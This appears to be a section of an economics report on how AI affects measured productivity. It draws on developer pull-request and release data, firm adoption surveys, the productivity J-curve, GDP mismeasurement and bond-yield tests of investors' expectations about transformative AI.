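Programming is the best place to trace AI's gains from a single task to a finished product, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before accepting.

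He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. They used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to remove trends that affected everyone. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, since the early adopters were already far more productive. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

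A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising with experience. The company's output had nearly doubled by the tenth month. With strict controls for changes over time, the estimated gain from AI is about 50% at the observed level of use. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

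As the amount of code grew, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated checks came to cover more code than human reviewers did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers didn't have to undo changes at a higher rate, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered. The company put no limit on AI spending and wanted its staff to experiment, so its gains are probably near the top of what other firms could expect. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

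Counting pull requests doesn't measure how many products are released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, through to the release of finished software. It compares each developer who adopts an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

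| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers write 17 times as much code but release 30% more software. Demirer and his co-authors explain the difference with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two best fits their results. If there were just one such stage, and code and later human work were equally important, unlimited code without more human work would raise output by only 26%.

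This is some of the most direct evidence for weak links, because it comes from AI rather than older machines. But it concerns the steps in making one product, so σ between industries may be higher. Counting releases could also understate the gain if each release now contains more.

Consumers have gained less than either measure implies. Demirer and colleagues find that the number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces they study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps has almost no users. Many may be bad, or people may need time to find the good ones.

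Even a larger gain in software would be hard to see in national statistics. The industry is about 2% of American GDP, so 30% more output from the same resources would raise economy-wide productivity by only about half a percent.

### How widely firms use AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American firms whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Use is highest in information, finance and professional services and lowest in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants. Larger firms generally use it more.

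A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole accounts department relies on AI. Soto and colleagues cite surveys in which AI use remains shallow even where it is widespread, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Under Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 and the 35% productivity gain in their modest scenario, AI would have raised TFP by only about 0.25% in total so far. The weak statistics are therefore roughly what one would expect at this level of use, and they provide little evidence about what would happen if firms used AI for most of their work.

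### Investment that nobody counts

Measured productivity may also be lower than true productivity. A technology like electricity or AI requires retraining and reorganising, which are investments, but accountants record only their cost. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and the firm takes five of them off their usual work to redesign the business around AI. It now sells 95 units with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. If those five people had built a new office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output and measured productivity wouldn't have changed. A year later the five return to their old jobs, and the new way of working raises output to 110, so measured productivity rises by 16%. Statisticians attribute the rise to better technology,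 although part of it is the return on the earlier investment. On a chart, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

Syverson says that for earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade, and the total error could be more than 10%. He thinks it is too early to know where the economy is on AI's curve. The company with the doubled output target is a small example of the delay. Its developers needed months of practice, and the company was still working out how to review their code.

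The J-curve arguably makes claims about AI hard to test, because slow measured growth fits both a failed technology and a successful one in its early years. But unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising relative to output, which limits how much growth it can hide. If true growth were 10% a year and measured growth 2%, unmeasured investment would have to reach 8% of measured output after one year and 25% after three, a larger share than all measured investment in the United States. Unmeasured investment could plausibly hide an extra percentage point of growth for ten years, but it could not hide explosive growth for more than a year or two.

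### Output that GDP misses

GDP leaves out some of AI's benefits. A free chatbot that helps someone understand a medical letter adds nothing to GDP beyond the advertising it carries. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid, based on how much money people would want to give it up. That is around 0.3% of GDP, so including it would make AI's estimated benefits somewhat larger without changing the overall picture.

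Services cause a different problem, because statisticians often infer their output from revenue. If AI lets a law firm draft twice as many contracts at half the price, revenue stays the same. Unless statisticians notice the lower price, they will record no increase in output. Soto and colleagues add that gains can be credited to the wrong industry, for example when they are counted in the output of a bank that uses AI built by a software company.

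### What interest rates say about expectations

Output statistics describe the past, but the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people would save less now if they expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, because an additional dollar later would be worth little to them if they were rich and nothing if they were dead. Borrowers would then have to offer a higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

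In the standard model of saving, the yearly real rate is

r ≈ ρ + γ·g + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. As before, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%.

Interest rates would move much less if investors thought AI might transform the economy than if they were sure it would. The table uses the same numbers to show the yield on a 30-year bond that pays once, at the end. In the second column, growth may jump from 2% to 10% after ten years. In the third, growth stays at 2%, but everyone may die before the bond pays out.

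| Probability investors assign | Yield if they expect fast growth | Yield if they expect extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 8.3% | Nobody would lend |

A 10% chance of either fast growth or human extinction has little effect on the bond's value, because most of that value comes from the other 90%. The bond's payout would be worth little to people who had become much richer through fast growth, and after extinction there would be no one to use it.

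The test depends on expected growth raising real rates, which some earlier research had doubted. Chow and his co-authors used surveys of expected inflation to calculate real rates in different countries, and found that rates are higher where people expect faster growth. They concluded in 2023 that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next 30 years.

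The real yield on thirty-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds rose from slightly below zero in late 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025. But much of the rise came in 2022, when central banks were raising rates to fight inflation and ChatGPT came out only at the end of the year. Long-term real rates in 2025 were also lower than in early 2000, during the last technology boom, when similar bonds yielded more than 4%.

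Short-term interest rates also show no sign of an imminent takeoff. According to Li, the Federal Reserve's policy rate was 3.5% to 3.75% in the summer of 2026 and core inflation was 3.3%, so the real rate was barely above zero. But because the Federal Reserve sets this rate, it reflects investors' beliefs less well than long-term bond yields do.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct reaction in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by measuring how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell for both government and corporate bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases made transformative AI seem more likely. Within the standard model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, perhaps because the new systems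 were less impressive than they had feared or hoped. However, the sample is small, and other events in the weeks after a release also affect bond yields.

### Objections to the interest-rate test

Investors may be wrong about AI. Most of them have no special knowledge of it, and an investor who does can't easily correct the price. A bet against 30-year bonds pays off only once other investors come to agree, and an investor who expects extinction needs them to agree before it happens. The test by Chow and his co-authors therefore measures investors' expectations, which are worth knowing but don't settle whether AI will transform the economy.

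People may also react to AI by saving more. An accountant who expects to lose her job in five years has good reason to save, even if GDP is about to grow rapidly, because the formula depends on her own future consumption. If wages might collapse while machines generate enormous profits, workers would want to own some of the machines beforehand. New products could have a similar effect. If money will soon buy an extra 50 years of life, a dollar in 2040 may be worth more than one today, so the prospect of growth would push interest rates down.

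Higher rates would not prove that investors expect a transformation either, because government borrowing can also raise them, as can companies competing for money to build data centres. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI could raise the neutral interest rate, the one that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, by encouraging firms to invest and households to spend. He also expected AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. A moderate rise in rates would be as consistent with that expectation as with a small chance of explosive growth.

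The test works best against confident predictions. A yield of 2.5% is hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of 10% growth within a decade. But the test can't distinguish a 10% probability of such growth from a zero probability, because uncertainty about impatience and γ alone changes the predicted yield by more than the 0.3 or 0.4 points in the table.

### Which observations would separate the models soonest?

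TFP statistics have the same weakness. Suppose that each quarterly reading misses the true growth rate by about two percentage points in either direction, as the past year's figures suggest, and that the errors are independent. Economists who knew what the growth rate would be without AI could then expect to detect a change only after the following delays.

| Extra TFP growth per year | Source of the figure | Time needed to detect it |
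|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu | About 800 years |
| 0.68 points | Aghion and Bunel | About 9 years |
| 3.6 points | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | Less than a year |

The data since 2023 are good evidence that no broad growth explosion has begun, but they are useless for choosing between Acemoglu's estimates and those of Aghion and Bunel. They are also weak evidence about whether an explosion will come later, because in Jones and Tonetti's model the economies that explode and those that don't look alike for decades. Even an acceleration over the next few years would be ambiguous, because growth speeds up for a while when a useful technology spreads from a tenth of firms to half of them, whether or not the technology speeds up its own improvement.

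Software data may give the earliest warning because they arrive every month. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by about 40% and releases by 10% with autocomplete alone, and by 180% and 30% with all three generations of tools. In logarithms, releases rose by between a quarter and a third as much as commits in both cases. Much more capable AI therefore hasn't yet eased the bottleneck between writing code and releasing it. If agents learned to test, review and launch software, releases and the use of new apps would start to catch up with the amount of code. That would weaken the case for permanent human weak links in the industry where AI is strongest. The case would be considerably stronger if the gap persisted through several more generations of tools.

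Companies' measures of how much AI research is led by AI could change just as quickly, though outsiders can't yet check them. Bond markets could react within days. If long-term real rates clearly rose after successive AI releases, in many countries and without news about inflation or government debt, that would contrast sharply with what Andrews and Farboodi found, though it would still be evidence about investors' opinions.

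Comparing industries would take a year or two longer. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity in finance, information and professional services pulls away from that in industries such as construction and hospitality. Both trends have been fairly steady so far. A widening gap would show that AI was raising output outside experiments, but weak-link models also predict such a gap. The explosive models require the slow industries to speed up as well, either because machines take over physical work or because automated research improves everything at once.

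Arnon expects AI's contribution to growth to fade after adoption levels off. The strongest evidence of a larger effect would be total factor productivity (TFP) growth that kept rising year after year when most firms were already using AI heavily, because the spread of a useful tool could no longer explain the rise.
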